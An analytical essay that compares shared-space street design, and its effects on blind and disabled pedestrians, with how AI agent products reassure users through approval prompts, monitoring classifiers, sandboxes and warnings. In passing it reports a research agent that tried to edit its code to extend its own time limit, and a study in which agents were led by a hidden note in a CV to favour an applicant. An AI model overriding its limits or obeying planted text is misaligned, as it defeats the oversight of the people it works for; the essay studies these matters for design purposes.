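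The researchers drew straight lines between the scores to look for a height that would be equally demanding for both groups. For the square kerb, the physical group's score rises from 15 to 29 between 25 and 50 mm, while that of cane and guide dog users falls from 40 to 17. If x is the height above 25 mm, the lines meet where

15 + 0.56x = 40 − 0.92x

so x is about 17, and the kerb is about 42 mm high. After doing this for all the shapes and groups, Transport Scotland suggested a range of 40 to 48 mm, but warned that nobody had tested those heights and that it would be wrong to recommend them yet.

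Equal effort is a doubtful basis for a compromise. In the UCL trial, two people failed to notice a 40 mm kerb, and someone who misses a kerb may find it easy because she did not know it was there. The consequences of failure also differ, since a blind person who misses the kerb walks into the road, while a wheelchair user who cannot climb it usually has to look for another way up. Being unable to climb the kerb is serious too, especially for someone stuck in the carriageway with traffic coming, but designers conventionally solve this by keeping the kerb and lowering it at crossing points, with blister paving to warn blind people that it has gone.

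That answer works only if there are enough crossings in the right places. In interviews for the Scottish research, both visually and physically impaired people said that there were too few, and that reaching one often meant a long detour. Edwards and colleagues report that some wheelchair and scooter users avoid lowered kerbs because the slope and the bumps together make them feel they might tip over. Some of them preferred to steer over a kerb of medium height. Wheelchair users can therefore gain a lot from a street without kerbs, as advocates of shared space say. Some wheelchair users felt safer and more confident on continuous footways, where the pavement carries on at the same level across a side road.

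### Surveys of people who stay away

Researchers can only count the blind people who avoid a street by asking them somewhere else. Guide Dogs announced the results of a national survey under a headline saying that blind and partially sighted people saw shared-surface streets as "no go" areas. The charity was running a campaign called "Say NO to Shared Streets", so its headline is not a neutral summary, but Moody and Melia think the finding fits with MVA's.

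Lord Holmes of Richmond, a blind Conservative peer, ran the best-known survey for his 2015 report *Accidents by Design*. Road Safety GB's *Shared spaces cause ‘confusion, chaos and catastrophe’* (2015) reports that his online questionnaire drew 852 responses in March and April of that year, 614 of them complete. Of the respondents, 63 per cent reported a negative experience of shared space and 35 per cent said they actively avoided it. Holmes concluded that over a third of people had been "planned out of their local community".

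The survey cannot support that conclusion because its respondents were self-selected. Suppose that only 10 per cent of the public avoid shared spaces, but that they are five times as likely as others to fill in a questionnaire about them. If one in ten of the others replies, then out of every 1,000 people, 90 non-avoiders and 50 avoiders reply. Avoiders then make up 36 per cent of the replies, almost exactly what Holmes found. The survey provides no way to determine whether the real ratio was five, two or one.

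A survey like this can show that more than a handful of people avoid shared space. If the percentages refer to the 614 complete questionnaires, about 215 people said they stayed away. Even if everyone who left the questionnaire unfinished was content with shared space, about 45 per cent of the 852 respondents would still have reported a bad experience. A survey can also collect explanations and reports of accidents that never reached the police. Holmes said the responses indicated significant under-reporting, though police records also miss many collisions on ordinary streets.

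Some respondents were drivers. Holmes quotes one who called shared space a nightmare that he avoided if he could, and drivers who take another route leave the street quieter. Holmes acknowledged this effect in a House of Lords speech in October 2015, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Shared Spaces Debate* (2015). He said that if supporters really wanted to keep traffic out, they should argue for that openly instead of using "unconsenting pedestrians as human shields". This is a strong objection to induced caution in general, because it means a council deliberately puts pedestrians at risk to make drivers slow down.

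The interviews in Ashford missed anyone who had stopped going to the square, so they understate avoidance, the opposite bias to the Holmes survey's. The true level of avoidance is probably between the two results, and only a survey of a random sample of local residents, with enough disabled people in it, could measure it.

In 2025 RNIB ran a larger survey on a related design, asking 1,197 blind and partially sighted bus users about stops where passengers have to cross a cycle track to reach the bus. Edwards and colleagues report that 30 per cent had come across such stops. Of those who had, 55 per cent had changed their routes, 49 per cent made fewer journeys and 14 per cent no longer went out. People with strong feelings may again have been more likely to reply, and these stops are not shared spaces. But blind pedestrians face much the same problem there, since they have to cross quiet traffic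 without seeing whether it will give way.

According to Holmes, supporters of shared space dismissed the matter as affecting only blind people, which is a poor defence even if it is true. Some readers who commented on Road Safety GB's article had better arguments. One pointed out that people happily use supermarket car parks, where cars and pedestrians mix at very low speeds, and argued that an informal layout ought to make drivers more aware of a partially sighted person. Another thought that regular users of a shared space develop unwritten rules that make it more predictable, but that newcomers don't know them. If he is right, experience will help blind people less than others, because they have fewer ways to observe what everybody else is doing.

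### Features that councils put back

Most shared spaces that have lasted contain some of the features that shared space was meant to remove. De Drift has bollards and tactile strips, and some Dutch schemes later added formal crossings. Most people interviewed in Ashford asked for formal crossings without being prompted.

Holmes told the Lords that councils had reinstated crossings or traffic lights in Hackbridge, Warwick and "tens of other schemes", and that the Isle of Man had dropped a proposal after consulting residents. He named only those places. Nobody seems to have counted how many British schemes councils have altered or left alone, so we cannot say whether reversal is normal. Councils may also restore a crossing because residents complained, even if the street had not become more dangerous.

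Another common addition is a strip closed to vehicles along each side of the street, often without a kerb. Nottinghamshire County Council's *Shared Surface or Shared Space Streets and Squares* (2026) calls this a protected zone and suggests marking it with kerbs, textured paving or an unbroken colour contrast. A blind person can then walk the length of the street without negotiating with anyone. Moody and Melia thought the two most useful lessons missing from the government's 2011 guidance were physically protected safe zones and clearly visible crossings.

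Each of these features gives drivers back some certainty. A line of bollards shows them where pedestrians will be, much as a kerb does, and drivers who trust it may speed up. People felt at ease in Hereford despite its low kerb, so a street can probably have a clear edge and still be pleasant if traffic is light. On a busy street, a protected zone may be the main reason blind people can use the street, which raises the question of what removing signs and signals adds.

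### Law and policy in Britain

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires councils to consider how their decisions affect disabled people. This public sector equality duty does not prescribe a kerb height or forbid level surfaces. A council may have complied if it carefully considered the effect on blind people before going ahead, but probably not if it never asked them. In 2015 Holmes said that residents were taking legal action against three councils, claiming that shared space had discriminated against them under the Act.

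The Department for Transport's 2011 guidance encouraged councils to reduce demarcation. TransportXtra's *Retain kerbs in shared space says guidance circulated by DfT* reports that, while this guidance was still in force, the Department also circulated advice from the National Federation of the Blind of the UK that urged councils not to remove kerbs. A covering note told councils to read this advice alongside the official guidance, although the two documents gave rather different advice.

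In January 2018 CIHT published the review that proposed dropping the term "shared space", and the government's official advisers on disabled people's transport then assessed it. That July, in its *Inclusive Transport Strategy*, the government asked councils to pause any level-surface scheme still at the design stage, and suspended the 2011 guidance while it commissioned research and wrote a replacement. CIHT's *Government calls for shared space pause* (2018) reports that the strategy acknowledged "mixed views" on shared space, and that groups representing visually impaired people had called the schemes dangerous and hard to navigate. Peter Dickinson, who chaired CIHT's urban design panel, said he understood the reasons for the pause, because some councils might not have paid enough attention to the Equality Act. He expected pressure for such schemes to continue, since councils often want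 to use them to revive town centres.

Designers worried that councils would apply the pause too widely. PJA's *Inclusive Transport Strategy* (2018), a note by a British transport consultancy, argued that the government was reacting to major streets such as Exhibition Road, and that people might wrongly take the pause to cover quiet residential ones. The government soon agreed. In *Shared space schemes*, a letter to council chief executives dated 28 September, the ministers Malthouse and Ghani (2018) clarified that the requested pause applied only to level surfaces in places with many pedestrians and vehicles, such as high streets and town centres. It did not cover new residential streets, existing ones with very little traffic, or schemes that had already reached a planning application.

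The letter's pause also did not cover most of the features meant to make drivers uncertain. Councils could still reduce signs, remove signals, and remove or alter crossings, as long as they kept the pavement at a different height from the road. Malthouse and Ghani added that formal crossings are particularly important for visually impaired people, and that councils should consider how to meet that need in every scheme. The pause therefore followed the evidence on kerbs quite closely but did little about the difficulty of crossing a road by negotiating with drivers.

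The "temporary" suspension has lasted for years. In April 2026 Nottinghamshire described the 2011 guidance as "currently suspended and not replaced". Practitioners have been waiting for a revised *Manual for Streets*, which is due to combine the 2007 and 2010 manuals. In a written answer of April 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Roads* (2025), a minister said that the Department had not set a publication date. Huseyin's *Draft of long-awaited new Manual for Streets lacks ‘technical clarity’* (2026) reported that the Department had sent draft chapters to a select group of transport planners, some of whom found them repetitive and closer to a discussion document than to practical guidance. CIHT's *Department for Transport set to Update Manual for Streets* (2026), from the same month, said the text was under detailed review before final publication and told practitioners to keep using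 the old manuals.

The new manual still does not seem to have appeared. Parallel Parliament's *Roads* (2026) records a minister referring to the two existing manuals in an answer of June 2026. *A best practice guide to community consultation and engagement* (2025), which Active Travel England, the government's walking and cycling agency, updated in September 2026, still lists both. So the 2010 manual, which dropped the earlier condition that traffic should be light, remains in use, although the guidance devoted to shared space has been out of force since 2018.

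Local authorities have filled the gap in different ways. Nottinghamshire allows level surfaces only on short stretches with low or very low traffic, and not in developments that mainly house older or disabled people. Developers must supply an equality impact assessment and an alternative way for visually impaired people to navigate. Surrey County Council's *Continuous level surface streets* is more permissive. It allows narrow streets with little traffic to have no defined carriageway, and other streets to have an "advisory" pavement marked by low or flush kerbs, which blind people in the UCL trial could not reliably find. Active Travel England's *About shared spaces* warns that shared surfaces pose particular risks to people with sensory impairments or differences in processing information, and that blind people need tactile features to find their way.

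Wales is preparing to revise the guidance for its walking and cycling law, the Active Travel (Wales) Act 2013, and Transport for Wales commissioned the review by Edwards and colleagues to support that work. They found that the research varied widely in quality and that many reports gave too little detail about their methods. They also warned that differences in layout between areas can confuse disabled people and may lead them into danger. A blind person who has learned what a ribbed strip means in one town may find that it means something else in the next, or that there is no strip at all.

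## What withholding reassurance from an agent's user would mean

Tim Harford, a British economist and journalist, compared Monderman's junctions with automation several years before AI agents went on sale, in an excerpt from his book *Messy* that the Guardian published on 11 October 2016. Ladkin (2016), in *Tim Harford on Automation and Safety*, told a mailing list for safety engineers the same day that the excerpt covered an air crash, driverless cars and the shared spaces of Drachten and Bohmte. The cases are related because people pay less attention when a system seems to have everything under control.

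Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot shut off in a storm, and the pilots had too little experience of flying without it in such conditions. Wink describes in *Creativity is ‘Messy,’ notes on Tim Harford’s 2016 book* how the captain woke from a nap and had three minutes to work out which of the conflicting alerts were false alarms.

Harford's explanation, quoted in Boing Boing's review of his book *Messy*, is that automation can hide a lack of skill for a long time while removing the practice that would build it. It also tends to fail in unusual situations, when the person taking over needs more skill than usual. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes much the same argument. Bangor University's *Human safety drivers in Uber robotaxis could lose skills* applies it to the people who supervise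 self-driving taxis.

Harford proposed reversing the roles, so that the pilot flies and the computer watches, ready to step in. Monderman's junctions fit this idea fairly well, since drivers at De Drift do work that the traffic lights used to do. With an AI agent, the user would sort the files herself, and the software would warn her if she was about to delete something that a colleague had opened that morning. But she would then lose most of the reason for using an agent. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, that agents likewise lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action.

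An economist who reviewed Harford's *Messy* for Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-up companies, represented the amount of mess as m, from 0 for complete order to 1 for complete disorder. On an ordinary flight, m = 0 is best, with the autopilot on. On a rare bad flight, the pilots do better if m was above 0 on earlier flights, because they have had some practice. He objected that Harford never asks how high m would have to be, or whether millions of hours of extra manual flying would do more harm than the few crashes they prevented. He also suspected that a little more mess might do only harm, and that the choice might be between a lot of mess and a lot of order.

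The same calculation applies to agents. Suppose a designer adds a 30-second pause to every task, one task in 1,000 goes badly wrong, and the pause lets users catch half of those failures. Users would then wait 60,000 seconds, or about 17 hours, for each failure prevented. That is worthwhile if a typical failure wipes out a month's work, but not if it misplaces a photograph.

### Earlier uses in software

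Few writers seem to have applied shared space to AI agents, but several applied it to websites, mostly before 2010. The best known is the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. A draft of his 2008 book *The Future of the Internet* (Zittrain, 2006) described Drachten as *verkeersbordvrij*, or free of traffic signs, and said that Wikipedia began the same way. Early Wikipedia had few rules and no gatekeepers, and anyone could change any page immediately.

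Zittrain acknowledged limits to the comparison. He thought that removing the signs and rules from Manhattan might produce gridlock. He also described GNE, an earlier encyclopedia project that refused to have editors and failed. He listed rules that Wikipedia later adopted, such as a limit of three reversals a day on any one article. But he assumed that Drachten was safer without signs, which the collision record at De Drift does not support.

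The most useful detail for agents is his remark that the wiki software "made the price of a mistake low". It stored every version of every page, so anybody could undo vandalism with a few clicks. Wikipedia removed the gatekeepers but kept a strong safeguard that streets lack, since nobody can undo a collision with a pedestrian.

Others borrowed the example more loosely. Masters of Media's *Why Digg.com just works* (2009) took it from Zittrain to discuss the news-sharing site Digg, and the blog post *Can citizen journalism unshackle us from structure, restore a sense of autonomy?* (2009) connected it with amateur reporting. Bollier, in *Fewer traffic signs, better safety*, extended it to free software and lobster fishing, arguing that people respect rules more when they have helped to make them. His argument concerns cooperation, while Harford's concerns attention.

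Jason (2006), in *Less signs, less accidents*, a post on a software company's blog, praised Monderman for showing that the answer was fewer rules. One reader suggested that a web page that needs three boxes of instructions is probably a bad page. Another replied that people have ancient instincts for judging fast-moving objects but none for computers. A third pointed out that a designer can limit the damage a user does on the web, but not on a road. This was a fair description of most websites in 2006, but an agent that can send emails and delete other people's files is in some ways more like a road.

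### How agent products reassure their users

When OpenAI introduced an "agent mode" for ChatGPT in 2025, its announcement assured users that "you're always in control", because the software asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it or take over at any point. Passi and Singh, who quote the announcement, object that a pause button doesn't help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. In their view, people can intervene usefully only if they also know what the system can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it, and without these conditions, controls offer only the appearance of supervision.

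Anthropic, another AI company, makes Claude Code, an agent for programmers. Its older default was to ask for approval before every file change and every command. In March 2026 the company added an "auto mode", in which a second AI model makes those decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls the old arrangement a "safe default" and the new one a "safer long-running alternative", with "safeguards monitoring actions before they run". "Safer" here means safer than --dangerously-skip-permissions, a setting that turns the checks off. Anthropic names that setting in the same sentence, so the claim is clear enough to an attentive reader. But a user who remembers only the word "safer" may think that the new mode is safer than reading each request herself.

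Anthropic's technical documentation, *Permission modes*, is plainer than the announcement. It states that the second model "reviews actions instead of you" and that each mode makes a different trade-off between convenience and oversight. It also lists the actions that skip the review, so the word "monitoring" in the announcement does not cover everything the agent does. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes the company's description of what the second model blocks, which includes actions that go beyond the task, affect systems it does not recognise as trusted, or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read.

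Auto mode has since become the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62 per cent of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Many people had therefore already given up some of the supervision the prompts were meant to provide, some by choosing a setting with "dangerously" in its name.

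Agent products also reassure users with features that limit the damage from a mistake. A sandbox confines the agent to a restricted part of the computer. A checkpoint, or an undo button, lets the user return files to an earlier state. These features do protect users, but a user who sees the word "sandbox" may assume that nothing the agent does can do harm, even if it is allowed to send emails from inside the sandbox. An undo button may restore the user's files without recalling a message that a customer has already read.

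### Six designs

Reassurance often comes with a safeguard, meaning anything that prevents a mistake or limits its damage. A designer can change either one without the other, so "withholding reassurance" could mean at least six different things.

| Design | What the designer does | Effect on what the user knows | Actual protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Removes a claim of safety that is false or exaggerated | More accurate | Unchanged |
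| Omission | Does not mention a safeguard that exists | Less complete | Unchanged |
| Candour | States truthfully what is uncertain | More complete | Unchanged |
| Exaggeration | Makes the danger look greater than it is | Less accurate | Unchanged |
| Friction | Adds a step that slows the user | Depends on the step | Unchanged, apart from mistakes caught during the step |
| Removal | Takes the safeguard away | Depends on whether the designer announces it | Lower |

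The table describes only what the designer changes. In any of the six cases, the user may respond by taking more care, which may or may not prevent harm.

### Deleting old files from a shared folder

Suppose nine people at a housing charity share a folder, and one of them, Ines, asks an agent to delete the old files. The agent selects 600 files that nobody has edited for two years. The charity still needs 20 of them, including the lease and the insurance certificate, which people read but never change. Passi and Singh call this kind of mismatch between a request and the resulting action the "goal-plan-execution gap".

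The software skips any file that somebody opened in the past week, and the folder keeps deleted files for 30 days. Ines sees a green tick and the message "All 600 files are safe to delete". Checking whether the action matches her request, as Claude Code's second model does, might not help, because she did ask the agent to delete old files. TechRadar's *Anthropic gives Claude Code new 'auto mode'* lists file deletion among the risky actions that the mode blocks, but an agent that blocked every deletion could not do this job.

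**Correction.** The designer removes the tick and the word "safe", so the message becomes "Nobody has opened these files in the past week", which is all the software has established. Similarly, a council might remove a painted crossing where drivers do not slow down. Passi and Singh describe a real control that was weaker than it looked. When Sakana AI tested its research agent, The AI Scientist, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the agent tried to edit the code to extend it. A screen that presented the limit as firm would have needed correcting.

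The designer can withhold reassurance by omission, showing only "Delete 600 files?" and not mentioning that the files can be restored for 30 days. Ines may then assume that the deletion is final and check the list. Nothing in the message is false, but a colleague who misses the lease on day 20 may not know that he can still restore it, and on day 31 he no longer can. The designer can reduce this problem by explaining the 30-day limit on a help page. The nearest street equivalent is a lamp post designed to collapse when a car hits it but painted to look like any other. It protects drivers without giving them a reason to drive faster.

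**Candour.** The message adds that 20 of the files look like contracts or certificates, and that the software cannot tell whether anyone needs them. Ines now knows which files to open. A general notice that AI can make mistakes is equally truthful but doesn't tell her which files to check. On a street, the equivalent of the specific message would be a temporary sign saying that the traffic lights are out of order.

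**Exaggeration.** The message falsely warns that deletion is permanent. A designer can also exaggerate without writing a false sentence, for example by showing the same red screen and alarm symbol for an empty file as for the lease. The painted bars that made Scottish drivers overestimate their speed worked in much the same way. Using many such alarms can make them less effective, because people tend to ignore warnings when there are too many, another of Harford's points in *Messy* that The Good Men Project summarises.

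**Friction.** Before the deletion goes ahead, Ines has to type the folder's name, wait ten seconds or open some of the files. The street equivalent is a speed hump. Typing the name slows her without telling her anything about the lease. Looking at all 600 files for five seconds each would take her 50 minutes, but looking at only the 20 doubtful ones would take less than two. Passi and Singh want deliberate points of friction where users can inspect, redirect or stop an agent, and they think the hard part is deciding when and where to put them.

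**Removal.** The designer switches off the 30-day storage, so that deletion is final. A council does the same kind of thing when it takes down a railing between a pavement and a busy road. Ines has a good reason to be careful if the software tells her about the change; otherwise the charity loses its protection without making her any more careful. Bollier mocked the argument that safety devices merely encourage reckless driving, saying that by that logic we should put sharp knives on dashboards. The knife would threaten the driver, as Tullock's spike would, but when Ines deletes the wrong file, the person who needs it may be a colleague.

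### Three designs behind the same screen

Three of these designs can show the bare message "Delete 600 files?" Suppose it worries Ines enough that she keeps 10 of the 20 needed files, whereas a reassuring message would have led her to delete all 20. Suppose also that her colleagues restore nine in ten of the needed files she deletes, as long as the 30-day storage exists and they know about it.

| Situation | Files lost with the reassuring message | Files lost with the bare message |
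|---|---|---|
| The storage exists and the designer stops mentioning it (omission) | 2 | 1 |
| The storage existed and the designer has switched it off (removal) | 2 | 10 |
| The storage never existed and the old message wrongly promised it (correction) | 20 | 10 |

Although Ines sees the same words and takes the same care in all three cases, the bare message halves the losses in two of them and multiplies them by five in the other. With omission, the result also depends on whether her colleagues know about the storage. If the designer's silence keeps them from finding out, ten files are lost instead of one.

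Anyone who proposes withholding reassurance therefore has to say whether the reassurance was true and whether the safeguard behind it will stay. Otherwise, the proposal could mean either honest labelling or an unannounced cut in protection.

### Which of the designs shared space resembles

The Wilson Quarterly (2008) groups warning signs, traffic lights and metal railings as the safety equipment that Monderman questioned, but these objects do different jobs. A warning sign only informs people, while a railing physically stops them from stepping into the road. Traffic lights keep cars and pedestrians apart in time, as long as drivers obey them. A kerb informs drivers and can also turn aside the wheel of a slow car.

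Removing a kerb is therefore removal in the sense used here, because it takes away the protection along with the signal. Drivers can see that the kerb has gone, so the council has in effect told them about the change, but a blind pedestrian may find out only by walking into the road. Monderman also started from a case in which the signal and the protection disappeared together. Big Think's *Want fewer car accidents?* cites the anthropologist James C. Scott, who says Monderman began by noticing that traffic flowed better when a power failure put the lights out.

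Shared space also omits reminders of some rules that stay in force. At De Drift, drivers should still give way to traffic from the right. Masters of Media notes that ordinary rules, such as the 50 km/h limit in the town centre, still applied in Drachten after most signs had gone. A driver who has forgotten these rules may feel less protected than she is.

Shared-space schemes use the other designs only in places. The roundabout at the Laweiplein adds friction, and the sign announcing that Makkinga has no signs is an example of candour. Exaggeration is harder to find, because the danger drivers sense in a street without kerbs is at least partly real.

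Most shared-space schemes, which are the main precedent, therefore combined omission with removal. The collision figures from Haren and Drachten measure the combined effect, so they cannot be used to predict what would happen if a designer kept every safeguard and only stopped mentioning it. An interface that hides the 30-day storage but keeps it running is closer to the collapsing lamp post than to De Drift. To copy De Drift more closely, the designer would also have to switch the storage off.

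## How users respond to reassurance, warnings and friction

Withholding reassurance from an agent's users is meant to make them more careful. The largest record of what users actually do comes from Anthropic, which can count how often people approve or refuse the actions that Claude Code proposes. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it published many of these figures to explain why it was replacing approval prompts with auto mode, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly.

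### Approval prompts in everyday use

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Both figures leave out actions that users had allowed in advance, and they give more weight to people who answer more prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it calculated them in the same way. If they are comparable, refusals fell from 7 in 100 prompts to 3 in 100. Fading attention would explain the fall, but so would a newer agent that proposes fewer foolish actions.

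Careful users can also have a high approval rate. If one prompt in 200 is dangerous, a user who reads every word and never makes a mistake will approve 99.5 per cent of prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks an approval rate of 97 per cent means many people click by reflex. It adds that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan describes in ordinary language what the user is about to get, whereas a prompt often contains only a line of code. Rejecting a plan may also only be a request for changes, so the gap between the rejection rates of 39 and 3 per cent probably exaggerates the difference in attention.

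Many users reduce the number of prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in effect lets it do almost anything.

Anthropic also studied how users' habits change with experience, in work reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rises gradually with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026). But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with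 5 per cent for new users. A turn is roughly the work an agent does in response to one message.

The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day, so the most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. People who disliked the agent had probably left. Anthropic points out that some of the change may also come from people adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

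These figures suggest that experienced users stay attentive but stop reading each request, and step in when something looks wrong. The problems they respond to, though, are usually threats to their own project. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), had chosen a poor or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or had changed more than they asked (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. A user who interrupts often may therefore still miss an action that harms somebody else.

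### Planted dangers

Anthropic's most direct evidence on fading attention comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company to do coding work. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode's classifier, the AI model that reviews actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

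Testers refused about 17 per cent of the planted commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent once they had seen 50 or more prompts. This suggests that attention can fade within a single session. But each tester met only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quick clickers from the start. Anthropic does not report the size of the later group. If it had 200 people, the fall could hardly be due to chance. If it had 20, only one of them refused the command, and so few refusals would have about a 12 per cent chance of occurring even if attention had not changed. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work.

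Human reviewers and the classifier tended to catch the same commands. Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15 per cent), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5 per cent). Adding a human reviewer would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, though a more careful reviewer would have raised it further. Anthropic wrote in its earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, because the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

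### Independent evidence on prompts

Independent researchers have mostly had to rely on what users tell them. Wu and colleagues found that 64 per cent of the developers they studied often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely. The share was lower for any single kind, ranging from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools.

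Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make people more careful. Of the 147 respondents who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the 46 who had not. People who use agents a lot probably hear about more incidents and also click through more prompts, but most of the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

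The survey's respondents were volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing bots, duplicates and hurried answers, so the percentages describe this group rather than developers in general. Still, the result suggests that general awareness of danger may not be enough to make people careful.

Some inattention to approval prompts may be reasonable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving agents and files, and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those cases the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files, with some overlap between the two. For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, which the user cannot learn from the prompt. People may stop reading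 prompts partly because the prompts contain too little useful information, in which case making them more nervous would not help.

### Less use, more checking and better detection

Withholding reassurance could have three effects that are easy to confuse. Users may rely on the agent less or refuse more of its proposals, they may check its work more, or they may get better at telling its errors from its good work. Shared space is supposed to make drivers notice people and avoid hitting them, so drivers taking another road is not evidence that the design works. Similarly, users giving up on an agent is not evidence that withholding reassurance makes them better at spotting its errors.

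A simple measure separates better detection from mere nervousness. Let H be the share of bad actions that a user refuses and F the share of good actions that she refuses. Then

J = H − F

J is the share of bad actions a user refuses (H) minus the share of good actions she refuses (F). A nervous user who refuses 20 per cent of all actions at random stops a fifth of the bad ones, but her J is zero because H and F are both 0.2. A user who refuses 60 per cent of the bad actions and 5 per cent of the good ones has a J of 0.55. A study that measures only the number of refusals, or only how cautious people say they feel, cannot show which user is better at telling bad actions from good ones.

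### Warnings

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people do realistic jobs with agents rigged to act as if an attacker had manipulated them. In one task, a hidden note in a CV made the agent favour a particular applicant. Each participant saw one of three warnings. About one in twelve noticed anything odd with a disclaimer at the start, one in five with a small reminder beside each of the agent's answers, and one in four with an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious.

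The more insistent warnings seem to have helped, but Li and colleagues give two conflicting sets of group sizes, so it is uncertain by exactly how much. Every group got a warning, so we cannot tell whether the disclaimer did any good. The interrupting alert also had an advantage that a product might lack, because the researchers knew where the attacks were. A real alert would miss some attacks and go off for many harmless actions. Even with this advantage, about three quarters of the people who got the alert noticed nothing wrong. The alert helped most where checking was easy, as with a cover letter, and much less with travel bookings and email.

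Warnings also reassured some people. Participants who missed the attack often said afterwards that they trusted agents more, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". People may take visible warnings as a sign that the system is checking for problems, so a designer who adds warnings to keep users alert may also give them another reason to relax.

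A milder approach is to mark doubtful passages as people read them. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a tool that flags overconfident claims, possible fabrications and flattery in chatbot answers. Of 45 users, 44 said it made them more aware of possible harms, and 38 said they had become more cautious while still finding AI useful. Their overall trust did not measurably change. However, users who feel more cautious may not catch more errors.

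### Checking without finding the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew some Python six short programming tasks each, to do with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third it contained a visible error, which made the automatic checks fail, and in the rest it contained a hidden error, which the checks did not catch. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was correct.

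Outcomes were available for 71 tasks with a hidden error. In 65, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks. In 40, they looked into a risk relevant to the task, and in 35 this produced evidence that exposed the error. They recognised it as an error in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They also fixed two errors that came to light in other ways, for a total of 28 out of 71, or 39 per cent.

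One task shows where the checking went wrong. The agent wrote a function to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would probably not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a user has to suspect refunds in particular, and general unease would not lead her to them.

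Participants mostly did not know when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the hidden error unfixed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but beginners were not correspondingly less confident. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

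The warning about the automatic checks stated the uncertainty truthfully, but most of the errors evidently still got through. Every participant received the warning, so the study cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. One participant reported running the checks and, when they passed, assuming the solution was correct.

### Steps that force people to think

Some designers go beyond warnings and use cognitive forcing functions, which make people engage with a problem before or while the AI helps them. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which reports that these functions can reduce overreliance on AI, meaning that people accept fewer of its wrong answers. This result is closer to people detecting errors better than to people using AI less, but it concerns AI that gives advice rather than agents that act.

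The evidence for agents is indirect. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Finding and repairing an error takes time, so the difference does not show that a compulsory five-minute delay would help. Participants who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

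Giving users something specific to inspect may work better than making them wait. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who looked at diffs, which show the lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. But people who look at diffs may be more careful in general, so showing diffs to everyone might not have the same effect.

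Friction takes time even when each step is short. In a simulation in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve all 18 of an agent's actions took 142 seconds, or about 8 seconds per action. At that rate, 200 prompts a day would take 26 minutes. If the user's attention fades as it seemed to in Anthropic's experiment, later reviews would also give less protection than earlier ones.

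### Experience of failure

Users might take more care after seeing an agent fail, and a designer could arrange failures on purpose. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, several people said they had started to check an AI's work properly only after it let them down. One said that catching an AI citing an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it".

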